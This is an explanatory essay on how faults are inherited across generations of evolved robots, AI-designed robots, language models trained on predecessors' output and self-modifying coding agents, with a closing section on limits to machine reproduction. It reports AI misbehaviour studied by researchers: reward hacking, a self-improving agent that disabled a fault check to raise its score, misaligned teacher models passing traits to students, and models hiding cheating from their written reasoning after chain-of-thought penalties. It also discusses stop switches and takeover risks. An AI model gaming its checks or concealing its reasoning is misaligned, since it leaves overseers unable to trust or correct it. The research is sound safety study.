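The university's announcement says that the fastest robots more than doubled their speed. That is about right for the first four runs together, but not for the fifth, which had a head start. The third run is the best evidence that evolution improved the robots' bodies, because speed doubled even though the motor settings couldn't change.

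About 4% of the attempts to build a robot failed, for example because the glue didn't hold or the arm bumped into something. The computer gave those robots a score of zero, which eliminated them. It also checked every new description before construction and rejected many more robots because they were too heavy, had no motor, would fall over during assembly or had colliding parts. Random mutations of one-cube robots failed this check about 19% of the time, and those of three-cube robots 55% of the time. So even with a code designed to produce buildable robots, mutations were more likely to fail as the robots became more complicated, which is consistent with Drexler's argument about machines.

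The scores were also noisy. The best robots often did worse when the arm rebuilt them from the same description and tested them again. The researchers told Ackerman, in *Mother Robots Build Children Robots to Experiment With Artificial Evolution*, that selection tends to favour consistent designs over the generations. That's plausible, but a mediocre design can still survive for a while on a lucky result. If ten robots are equally good and each gets one test, the one that scores best is the luckiest. In the first run, the researchers reduced this problem by testing every robot five times and using the median score. In the second, they built each robot three times.

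People still took the robots apart after each test and cleaned off the glue. In the fifth run they also held up unstable robots during assembly and switched off motors that might hit another cube. The mother robot never evolved. The same arm built every generation, and only the descriptions of the robots were passed on, so the arm's inaccuracies couldn't compound like those of Kowald's probes.

### Before and after the mother robot

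In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack published the first well-known experiment in which a computer evolved robots that people then built. According to *Toward Growing Robots*, the robots were made of bars and motors that lengthen or shorten, controlled by an evolved neural network. A 3D printer made the bodies, and people assembled them and added the motors. The robots evolved entirely in simulation, and Nitschke and Eiben point out that only the best result became a physical robot.

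According to Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), only a handful of physical robots had evolved bodies as of January 2015. The mother robot added 500 a few months later. In 2016, the Robot Baby Project put a new robot into the same arena as its parents. *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017) describes a proof of concept for a full life cycle in which robots can also learn.

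The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which followed in 2019, automated more of the construction. Printers make body parts of many shapes, and robot arms add ready-made computers, batteries, sensors and motors. Alan Winfield, one of its leaders, told Digital Trends in *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021) that the team wanted to breed robots "literally", as farmers breed animals. Eiben's related plan, the EvoSphere, would keep production in one central facility with a stop switch. Despite the article's title, Nitschke and Eiben judged that, as of 2022, real robots still didn't seem able to reproduce and evolve.

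### AI models as robot designers

Evolution makes blind changes and needs many tests to find a good one, while AI models can start from existing engineering knowledge. In *Debate2Create* (2025), language models debate changes to a simulated robot's proportions and to the reward that trains its controller, and a fixed simulator score determines the winner. *Debate2Create* reports scores up to 3.2 times the default design's for a robot called Ant, and about 9 times for one called Swimmer. These robots exist only in simulation.

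The best evidence on physical robots comes from MIT, where Nehme, Nam and colleagues (*RoboBuilder*, 2026) gave four AI models about 3,000 toy-like parts and asked them to design robots that could cross ten obstacles, such as a wall, a rope and a seesaw, at three levels of difficulty. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model could test its designs in a simulator, and people built the ones that passed.

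In simulation, the models solved 98% of the tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the middle level and 48% at the hardest. An evolutionary algorithm with the same parts and the same number of simulations solved none. The models did much worse when one robot had to cross all ten obstacles, and the best crossed six.

Results on the real courses depended on the simulator. The first version used published data about the parts, and none of the 15 designs that passed in it crossed the real course in 44 tries. Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator by asking for measurements and studying videos of the failures. After these changes, 66% of the designs that passed in the simulator also worked in reality. On the two easier levels, the figure was 73%, rising to 93% after the models watched their failed robots and redesigned them. These retests used the same obstacles, so they measure how well the models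 can repair a known failure, not how well their next design will work.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, asked four OpenAI models to design a small robot gorilla and ran 23 checks on each design. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15, while those of the three older models passed between 4 and 6. The failed designs had missing mounting holes, a forearm that passed through a leg and an elbow motor that overlapped a side plate. People corrected the remaining faults in a gorilla design before printing and assembling it. Each model produced only one design, so the ranking of the older three means little, but Astra's lead is large.

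The same researchers also had GPT-6 Astra create the robots' movements. The model planned a motion, trained a controller to perform it in simulation, looked at the result and revised the plan or the training reward. In a survey, 57 people rated the movements 3.97 on average, compared with 3.60 when the model couldn't revise its planned motion.

In these experiments, an AI model designs the robot and a person or another machine builds it. The finished robot doesn't design anything, so faults pass from one design to the next through the descriptions, notes and simulators that the designer reuses.

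### How faults get into the designs

The mother robot's score can reward a robot for falling over. Lehman and colleagues describe the same problem in Karl Sims's work in the 1990s, when he evolved simulated creatures for speed and some grew tall and fell over, which counted as moving fast. A tower of three motor cubes would be 18 cm tall, and toppling would move its centre about 12 cm. In a 4-second test, that would score 3 cm/s, slightly better than the 2.8 cm/s of the fastest robots at the start of the fourth run. Brodbeck and colleagues don't report that this happened, and the robots that later reached 6.7 cm/s would have beaten the tower. On a harder task, though, the process might never have produced anything better than the tower.

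A designer that writes its own requirements can make the same mistake in both the requirements and the design. In a side experiment, Nehme and colleagues had Opus 5.5 set numerical targets for its robot, such as ground clearance and reach, before simulating it. Of the 88 designs that met every target, 67 still failed in the simulator.

The first RoboBuilder simulator assumed that a certain joint could resist more than five times as much twisting force as it really could. A designer using that simulator has no reason to reinforce the joint, and the added weight would lower the design's score if lighter robots score higher.

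The simulator assumed a perfectly built robot, but many RoboBuilder robots failed in reality because someone had assembled them slightly unevenly or because parts worked loose. The tests also didn't reward simplicity. The typical passing design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the one with the fewest pieces for the same task, and designs with more pieces were less likely to work on the real course. If robots had to build these designs themselves, every unnecessary piece would be another chance for a construction error.

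**A designer may reuse a part where the reason it worked no longer applies.** Some early RoboBuilder robots lost their battery boxes on a steep ramp. A designer could cause the same fault by taking a battery mount that works well on flat ground and copying it exactly into a robot for the ramp. Controllers have a similar problem. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* found that a controller learned by the parent helped its offspring less when their bodies differed more.

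Design programs might pass on fewer errors if they recorded their reasons. After each task, the RoboBuilder models wrote notes on what had failed and why, to use in later tasks, but a limited test found no large benefit. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes a design program that stores its rules together with the evidence for them. That evidence comes from a simulator, so a well-supported rule can still be wrong about real robots.

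### A fault that selection protects

One RoboBuilder failure shows how a fault could become permanent. Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked plastic wheels to cross a row of round bumps. The robot crossed them in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a bump. The simulator had set the friction between the plastic and the bumps at 0.39. After watching the video, Opus 5.5 lowered that value to 0.30 and replaced the wheels.

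Suppose nobody builds the robot, and the designer keeps using the wrong number. A friction of 0.39 means that a wheel can push with up to 39% of the weight resting on it before it slips. Suppose also that crossing the bumps takes a push of 35% of that weight, and that the designer chooses the lightest robot that passes in simulation.

The first design has rubber tyres with plenty of grip and weighs 300 g. One variant has no tyres and weighs 280 g. The simulator calculates that this variant's wheels can push with 39%, which is above the 35% needed to pass, so the variant replaces the original. In reality the wheels can push with only 30%, and the robot would get stuck.

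Later designs start from this one. After ten generations the frame and motors may be completely different, but the wheels still have no tyres. If a random change puts the tyres back, the robot gets 20 g heavier and loses to its competitors, so selection removes the repair.

The missing tyres spread because they raise the score, and the better the selection works, the faster they spread. By contrast, in a population of ten robots with parents picked at random, a random copying error that doesn't affect the score has a 1 in 10 chance of eventually spreading to all of them. An error that lowers the score has a smaller chance.

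Error-correcting codes can't help with this or any other design fault. Comparing several independent lineages might not help either. Random errors would usually differ between lineages, but every designer that uses this simulator has the same reason to leave off the tyres. The 15 designs that failed on the real course had all passed in the same faulty simulator.

A test on real bumps would reveal the problem immediately. To stop it from returning, someone also has to correct the friction value in every simulator that later designers will use. In RoboBuilder, each model corrected only its own copy of the simulator, for one redesign, and nobody checked the new value against other videos.

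### Do better designers make fewer of these faults?

The gorilla designs suggest that more capable models make fewer simple mechanical mistakes, but these models may also be better at finding designs that exploit a flaw in the test. Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 cases of AI systems that surprised their developers in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), many of them by exploiting a badly chosen score or a bug. They argue that modern AI models haven't solved this problem and can make it worse. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, cites an earlier finding that more capable systems exploit faulty rewards more.

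RoboBuilder gives rates, whereas a collection of striking cases can't show how often this happens. Opus 5.5 solved the most tasks in simulation, but at the two easier levels only 67% of its passing designs initially worked in reality, the lowest share of the four models; GPT-6 Astra had the highest, at 79%. This fits the worry, but each figure comes from fewer than 20 robots, so the difference could easily be chance.

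### Iida and Eiben on keeping control

Fumiya Iida, who led the mother robot project, thinks people will always be able to control such robots. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, he argues that evolving robots, unlike living creatures, will stay "within our expected boundaries and control" because engineers build up technology piece by piece and learn why each piece works. He adds that the small robots are too simple to become mothers themselves, but he sees no reason why later ones couldn't. He also says that robots that design their own successors would need careful monitoring.

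He is clearly right about the 2015 experiment, mainly because the robots were limited. A robot of five glued cubes can't build anything, and the process ends when people stop returning cubes to the rack. His argument from understanding is weaker. The researchers understood every cube and still had to test the robots to learn how they would move, and Iida himself says that some designs surprised them. So his argument doesn't justify "always", especially for robots that can build.

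Eiben and colleagues are more worried, but about future systems. They call robot evolution *second-order engineering*, because people design a process that designs the robots, which gives them less influence over the result. They describe three risks:

- *Multiplication*: robots reproduce too fast and use up space, energy or materials, like a plague of locusts.
- *Maladaptation*: robots evolve harmful ways of doing their task, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber.
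- *Domination*: robots become so much more capable than people that they end up making people's decisions for them, perhaps with good intentions.

Eiben and colleagues think that even robots as intelligent as animals could do serious harm, particularly in large numbers. They also expect evolving robots to adapt to the controls people put on them, so the controls would have to keep changing too. For example, robots could evolve features that people find lovable, such as big eyes, which might make someone hesitate to switch them off.

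Engineers can record a robot's full ancestry and inspect its description before anyone builds it, which is much harder with animals. This inspection would catch a forbidden part. It would be less likely to catch missing tyres, because the inspector would need to know the real friction to see that the robot needs them.

The multiplication risk doesn't apply to the mother robot, RoboBuilder or the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, since none of their robots can build another. It would apply to robots that could make successors outside a central facility. The domination risk is even more remote. Maladaptation can happen in all of these projects, because it needs only a score and a designer that tries to raise it. So far it has done little harm, because the robots are small and people usually notice when one gets stuck. Nehme and colleagues warn that full-size machines designed by AI could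 fail dangerously without anyone understanding the design, and would need much stronger checks.

Eiben's concerns apply especially well to the factory that Nitschke and Howard (2021) propose in *AutoFac*. It would design, build, test and recycle robots for years without human intervention, in the deep sea or on another planet. Nobody has built it, but they say that researchers have already demonstrated the technologies it would need. The factory would test its robots in the real environment and use the results to update its simulator, so it might well find design faults such as wheels that need tyres. But it would also choose many of the robots' tasks itself, as steps towards a broad goal that people had set. If it chose a bad task, its tests would favour robots that did that task well, and there might be nobody nearby to notice the mistake.

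## AI systems that write or train their successors

A trained AI model is a file of numerical weights, and a computer can copy that file exactly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, has more than 7 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up over 110 billion bits, and a cryptographic hash will show whether any of them has changed. So copying errors hardly matter for AI models. Faults get in when one model writes the text that trains the next, scores the next model's answers, or rewrites the program that runs it. People can also pass faults on by using the same faulty training process for one model after another.

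### How much of AI development AI does

AI models already help train their successors. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) notes that older models also write or rank the sample answers that developers use late in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and AI isn't yet speeding up the whole process significantly.

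AI could take over parts of the work without speeding it up much. If AI instantly did the steps that used to fill 10% of a project's time, the project would still take 90% as long as before. Google's conclusion is one company's assessment from October 2026, in a field that changes within months.

Whether a model passes its faults to its successor depends more on which steps in building the successor it does than on how much time it saves. A model that writes training data can pass on a fault even if people do everything else.

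### Traits hidden in training data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned cats. To keep words out of that data, Cloud and colleagues discarded the 23 to 38% of answers that broke the number format.

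A made-up model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's tendency to mention owls depends only on x, while the numbers it writes depend on x + y. Training the teacher on owls raises its x to 0.1, which also shifts its numbers slightly, because x + y is now 0.1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns to match those numbers. Since x and y affect the numbers equally, training raises each to 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's tendency to mention owls, even though it has never seen the word "owl".

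This works only because the student uses x for the same two things as the teacher. If another model's numbers depended on y and some third weight, imitating the teacher's numbers would not change its x. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, can't make the student worse at whatever the teacher was trained to do.

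As this suggests, most of their attempts to pass a trait between different models failed. That limit may not always hold, though. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) succeeded using ordinary language, and suspect that number lists were the obstacle.

The effect can also disappear when researchers change how they train the student. *Low-rank* training, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, which takes much less computing power than training every weight. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning with low-rank training but not when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it is an artifact of the method. Blank and colleagues (2026) also found it reliably only with low-rank training, but they see this as part of how the effect works and not as a reason to dismiss it. The original team got its most reliable results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models,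 but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so those results don't show whether the effect depends on low-rank training. If Nief and colleagues are right, the risk comes mostly from low-rank adjustments to an existing model and is much smaller when a company trains a new one in full.

Filtering the teacher's text also fails if the teacher doesn't write any. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a set-up in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores each word or piece of a word. The teacher was *misaligned*, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers wouldn't want, and the student still became misaligned. The teacher mainly determined which tasks the bad behaviour appeared in, while the data affected how much of it the student inherited.

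### An owl preference over ten generations

Those experiments stop after one student, so they show that a trait can be inherited but not what happens to it later. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*.

Researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that favoured owls, then had it write 30,000 number lists. They kept only the lists made of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each new copy wrote the lists used to train the next. The researchers ran three lineages and tested every model with 20 prompts that asked it to choose an animal.

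The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. The first generation of models mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 56% in the next generation and to 21% by the tenth.

Almost half of the trait disappeared in the first step, while the nine later steps each kept about 90% of what was left, on average. The two-weight model behaves similarly. Its first student keeps half the trait, and the second keeps all of that half because the numbers it imitates still correspond to a total of 0.1. Real training is less exact, so a little more of the trait is lost at each later step.

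In the earlier formula for construction errors, b is the share of a fault that each successor inherits. Here it would be about 0.9. Nothing adds to the owl trait in each generation, so it fades. Nobody has tested whether faults would build up if each model also added a new one.

The trait was also easy to miss. All of these models had trained with Qwen's default *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. When Vo and colleagues left it blank, the tenth-generation models no longer mentioned owls at all. But on all 20 prompts, their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as in the original owl models.

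To test whether this shift affected behaviour, the researchers added it to the internal activity of the original, untrained model. With the system prompt still blank, 19% of the model's answers mentioned owls. Shifts from two control lineages produced no mentions of owls. So the trait was still present in the tenth generation, though a test of behaviour alone would have missed it. An inspector could repeat the procedure with only the student and the original model, but would still have to recognise the strange behaviour when it appeared.

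The researchers chose two of the three lineages because their first models produced unusually many usable number lists, so the 21% figure isn't an estimate for a typical lineage. Among eight first models that differed only in their random starting conditions, the share of usable lists ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the first model answered mostly in words, so few of its lists passed the filter and the trait didn't reach the next generation. The experiment covers only one harmless trait in one small model, with low-rank training throughout.

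### When a trait gets stronger

Roe and colleagues looked for traits that grow from one generation to the next. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and misalignment, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. Another AI model scored the trait's strength out of 100. The researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as growth.

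When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In the experiments where models wrote free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs (about 4%). Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the number of starting examples. A superstitious model that began with 24 examples became more superstitious, but with 26 examples the trait had nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. With enough data, traits could hold steady for at least 20 cycles.

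The models whose traits did grow usually started writing nonsense. One ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis, which any user would notice.

The trait grew reliably when Roe and colleagues changed two things. They continued training the previous model instead of starting from the original, and they used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. They marked the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, so each cycle pushed the model a little further from the original. Some models reached an extreme form of the trait but often still wrote coherently, which would make the damage harder to spot. Going back to the original model at each cycle stopped nearly all of the growth.

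The preference rule more or less guarantees that the model is pushed in the same direction every time. The experiment shows what happens if people keep preferring the newer model's answers, but not how often they would. Roe and colleagues have a plausible case in mind, where users prefer flattery and a company keeps updating its model to suit them. In that case, the company would do better to restart from a clean model than to keep adjusting the current one.

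A model can also train on labels it wrote itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models a fault and then trained them on their own labels, using methods that make a model's answers more consistent. Two of the methods reduced *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) in 80% of runs. But every method made flattery worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

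This was a single round of self-training, so how much the flattery would grow over further rounds is unknown. The result does suggest that a process that removes one fault may strengthen another. Developers who checked only for reward hacking would have thought the training had worked.

### Model collapse

Models can also get worse in general when each one trains on its predecessor's output, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses *model collapse* to mean any decline in performance as developers use more AI-generated data over successive generations.

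Rare information is especially easy to lose. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the fact, so the new model can't learn it. Its successors can't recover the fact from its output either, so the loss is permanent, as in Muller's ratchet.

Common information gets less accurate too. Imagine that a "model" is an estimate of the average height in a country. The first estimate comes from 100 real people, and each later one comes from 100 imaginary people generated from the estimate before it. Each sample adds random error to the errors already there. If the average squared error from one sample is V, the total after G generations is G × V, which grows without limit.

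Now suppose each generation keeps all the earlier data, including the 100 real people, and adds 100 imaginary ones. By generation G, the newest sample is only 1/G of the data, so its error affects the estimate only 1/G as much and adds V/G² to the squared error. The total is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

which never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64V. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit.

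| Generation | Squared error if only the latest output is used | Squared error if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1V | 1V |
| 2 | 2V | 1.25V |
| 5 | 5V | 1.46V |
| 10 | 10V | 1.55V |
| 100 | 100V | 1.63V |

Keeping the original data makes a large difference, even at generation 100, when only 1% of the people in the sample are real. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, conclude that keeping the old data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that the share of real data can shrink towards zero without the error growing forever.

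*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) applies a much harder standard, comparing a mix of real and artificial data with the same amount of purely real data. It reports that collapse generally persists unless the artificial share becomes vanishingly small, and that collapse is generally worse in bigger models if the artificial data are poor enough. In the height example, the hundredth generation has a sample of 10,000 people and a squared error of 1.63V, but with 10,000 *real* people the error would be 0.01V. The paper's findings and the earlier result seem to conflict, but both can be right because the old data stop the decline, while the artificial data are a poor substitute for more real data.

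The original data work here as an external reference because no model in the lineage can change them. But they may not protect against a hidden trait. Vo and colleagues' models all started from a clean original, and the preference for owls was still passed on. Vo and colleagues say it's an open question whether such traits survive when a model trains on data from many sources.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

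A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. Because the agent can edit code, it can edit that program and so produce a successor without changing the model's weights.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started as one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older idea for a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each change instead.

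The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to make a new agent. The new agent then takes a programming test. It enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a mediocre agent may have a feature that becomes useful later.

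After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on problems in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The underlying language models never changed. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, or when each agent could build only on the latest version. So useful changes accumulated and helped the agents make further changes. The 80 new agents form a branching tree, so the best agent's line of descent was probably much shorter than 80 generations.

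Faults can accumulate in the same way. If a fault doesn't lower the score, selection doesn't remove it, and the agent's descendants keep it until one of them happens to edit that part of the code. A fault that raises the score will spread, like the wheels without tyres. In a side experiment, one descendant got a high score by disabling the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

The archive limits the damage somewhat, because a fault stays in one branch and older agents without it can still become parents. If each agent built on the latest version, a fault in one would pass to all later ones. Someone has to notice the fault first, however, since the system will keep favouring the branch with the best scores.

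*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several newer systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by how well their descendants do, because an agent can do well on programming tests but be bad at producing better agents. Judging parents this way might also expose a fault that does no harm until a few generations later. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so a new version is in use before anyone has tested it separately.

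In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the procedure for self-modification editable too. That gives them more ways to improve, but an agent could also introduce a mistake into the procedure that later agents use to make all their changes, including repairs.

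### A penalty on the wrong text

People can also cause inherited faults by setting up training incorrectly. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it to check whether a model is cheating, so they usually try not to reward or punish what it contains. Otherwise a model might learn to keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for taking shortcuts that Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning in one of its training runs. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose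 from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If actual cheating also rose by 26%, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was a small run and Google didn't use it for any released model, so no later model inherited the fault.

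Anthropic made a similar mistake that did affect released models. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error let the scoring system see the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

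Here the fault spread through the training process, like the wrong friction value in a simulator that several robot designers use. Every model that went through the process was exposed to the fault, even if it learned nothing from an earlier model. Correcting the process would protect later models but wouldn't undo the effect on models that had already been through it.

Redwood Research warns that this fault could also spread if developers use an affected model's reasoning to start off the training of a later one, which could then inherit the habit of leaving things out. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) give some support to this worry in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, where they found that training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. But this ability doesn't show that a model will hide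 anything, and nobody has followed this particular habit from one model to the next.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. OpenAI had accidentally scored the reasoning of some of its own models too, and it investigated and concluded that this probably hadn't done much harm. Redwood Research found most of that evidence convincing in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Ryan, one of Redwood's writers, guesses that the accidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and suspects other parts of their ordinary training instead.

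Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random training episodes would probably have caught Anthropic's error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all fine is about 1 in 4,000. But Opus 4.6's training also had an earlier, separate error that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

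## Limits on how far a machine can reproduce

An inherited fault does less harm if the machines that have it soon stop multiplying. A limit on reproduction is a useful backup for error-correcting codes and tests because it can work even when nobody knows what the fault is, although a fault can also disable the limit.

How easily an error can remove a limit on reproduction depends on the limit. If a machine needs salt from Earth to reproduce, a breakdown won't remove that need, because it won't give the machine a way to make salt. But if the machine stops reproducing when a built-in counter reaches zero, a broken counter may let it reproduce indefinitely. Random errors disable built-in limits more easily than they add abilities, so withholding something a machine needs is usually safer than relying on a part that stops it from reproducing.

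### Materials that only people supply

A machine can't reproduce once it runs out of parts. *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* describes a simulation called JohnnyVon 2.0, in which simple machines join into strands that copy themselves. When every free machine has joined a strand or some other structure, the copying stops.

People can deliberately limit how many times a factory copies itself by rationing the parts it cannot make. If each copy needs 4 tons of supplied parts, shipping 40 tons allows at most ten copies. Engineers find it hard to design a factory that makes the last few percent of itself, but if they succeeded, people would lose this means of control.

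Salt is one of two groups of materials that Ellery and Eiben plan to withhold from their lunar machines. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would depend on salt shipped from Earth, mostly for the acids and other chemicals that process lunar rock. Without it, they couldn't make transparent glass, silicone plastics and oils, drilling mud, some sensors or one type of magnet they need for motors. They also couldn't maintain the equipment that extracts metal from ore.

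The other group is tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the machines would get from the remains of metallic asteroids near the Moon's south pole. Cutting off the central supply there would stop them making tool steel, another type of magnet, light sensors and the heated parts of vacuum tubes. People could then limit what the machines make by cutting off supplies either from Earth or on the Moon.

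Neither switch would work immediately. Under the plan, the machines would recycle much of their salt, so existing stocks would last for a while. If the machines lost 5% of the salt in each round of processing, about half would remain after 13 rounds. Machines might also find asteroid metal elsewhere or take it from other machines. Salvage wouldn't allow unlimited growth because it can't increase the total amount of tungsten. But a machine that dismantled working machines could still replace the others.

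Whether the method works also depends on location. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. In a later paper, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) points out that central supplies can't control interstellar probes. Even on the Moon, the supply centres would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied. If each machine builds two more per generation, the 13th generation alone would need deliveries for about a million new machines.

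The Foresight Institute recommends making nanotechnology devices depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. This would at least prevent the machines from finding their own supply. To escape that limit, a lineage would have to acquire the equipment to make the substance, which would probably take many coordinated changes.

### Instructions sent from outside

People can also limit reproduction by keeping the building instructions outside the machines. In what Freitas and Merkle call a *broadcast architecture*, a transmitter sends the steps to all the machines, which carry out each one as it arrives. The machines don't need a computer or memory of their own, and they stop reproducing when people turn off the transmitter.

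Freitas and Merkle compare a machine that depends on transmitted instructions to a ribosome, which depends on messenger molecules from the cell's nucleus. In one experiment they cite, blocking a single type of messenger cut production of its protein by 98%. A transmitter should give people even tighter control, because they can turn it off completely.

Broadcasting also changes which errors a successor can inherit. The parent has no description to pass on, so a garbled transmission spoils only the machines under construction at the time. However, a parent with a bent arm could still build machines with bent arms. A design fault in the master copy would reach every machine under construction, but correcting that copy would fix the instructions for all later machines.

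The main danger is a machine that can record the broadcast and play it back, because that would make it an ordinary self-replicating machine. A random error is unlikely to add a recorder, but an engineer might add memory for convenience. Someone else could also transmit their own instructions, which is one reason to encrypt the broadcast, as Jacobstein suggests.

Distance also makes mistakes slow to correct. If a probe is 10 light years away, its builders can't see a mistake until 10 years after it happens, and the correction takes another 10 years to arrive.

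### Central production and stop switches

If one factory builds all the machines, as in Eiben's EvoSphere, people can stop reproduction by shutting it down. Computers can still combine and mutate the robots' descriptions, and the existing robots keep running, but nothing can build new ones.

Ellery and Eiben reject central production for the Moon as impractical because it would give up exponential growth, the main reason for using self-replicating machines. A central factory building 10,000 machines a year, the capacity of UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, would take about 160 years to build 1.6 million, while self-replicating machines with one generation a year would take 13 years. Supplying salt and metals centrally is a compromise, since the machines can still build each other as long as the deliveries continue.

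Keeping the machines in one place isn't always possible. *Evolution of Things* (Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011) argues that secure isolation could defeat the purpose of robot companions, waste-eating organisms or medical robots inside the body. It calls for people to have a "kill switch" for these, and a "freeze switch" that stops further evolution but leaves the system running. Someone would have to recognise when the machines were good enough to freeze.

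*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), NASA's report on the 1980 summer study of lunar factories, proposed using a signal from Earth to cut the main power of one factory, a group of them or all of them. According to the report, this should be easier than stopping living things, because a factory has a central power supply, while every cell in an organism produces its own energy.

If a machine stops only when it receives a signal, a broken receiver lets it keep running. A safer design stops the machine whenever a signal is absent, so a broken receiver stops it too. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, which require each robot to cut power to its weapons and movement within one second of losing its control signal. The power switch could still jam in the on position, and anyone who blocked the signal could shut down every machine,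 including any that people relied on.

### A counter modelled on telomeres

Human cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because the ends of their chromosomes, called *telomeres*, lose 50 to 200 letters of DNA at each division. Ellery gives their initial length as 10,000 to 15,000 letters and the critical length, at which division stops, as 4,000 to 6,000. A cell that starts at 10,000, stops at 5,000 and loses 100 letters per division can divide 50 times, which is close to the limit biologists have measured.

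The NASA study had already suggested something similar for factories, with a list of generation commands in the instructions and one command crossed off after each replica. Ellery's version is physical. His machine stores its description in magnetic memory cells and has a tail of blank cells attached. Each blank cell allows one round of reproduction, which has four steps:

1. The machine physically removes one cell from its own tail.
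2. A second counter sets the number of successors for this round, normally two.
3. The machine builds a successor's hardware, with a tail as long as its own shortened one.
4. It copies its description into the successor's memory.

The machine repeats the last two steps for the second successor. When its tail is gone, it can't reproduce again.

The parent has to shorten its own tail because, unlike a dividing cell, it still exists after it reproduces. If only the successors had shorter tails, the parent could keep building new machines forever.

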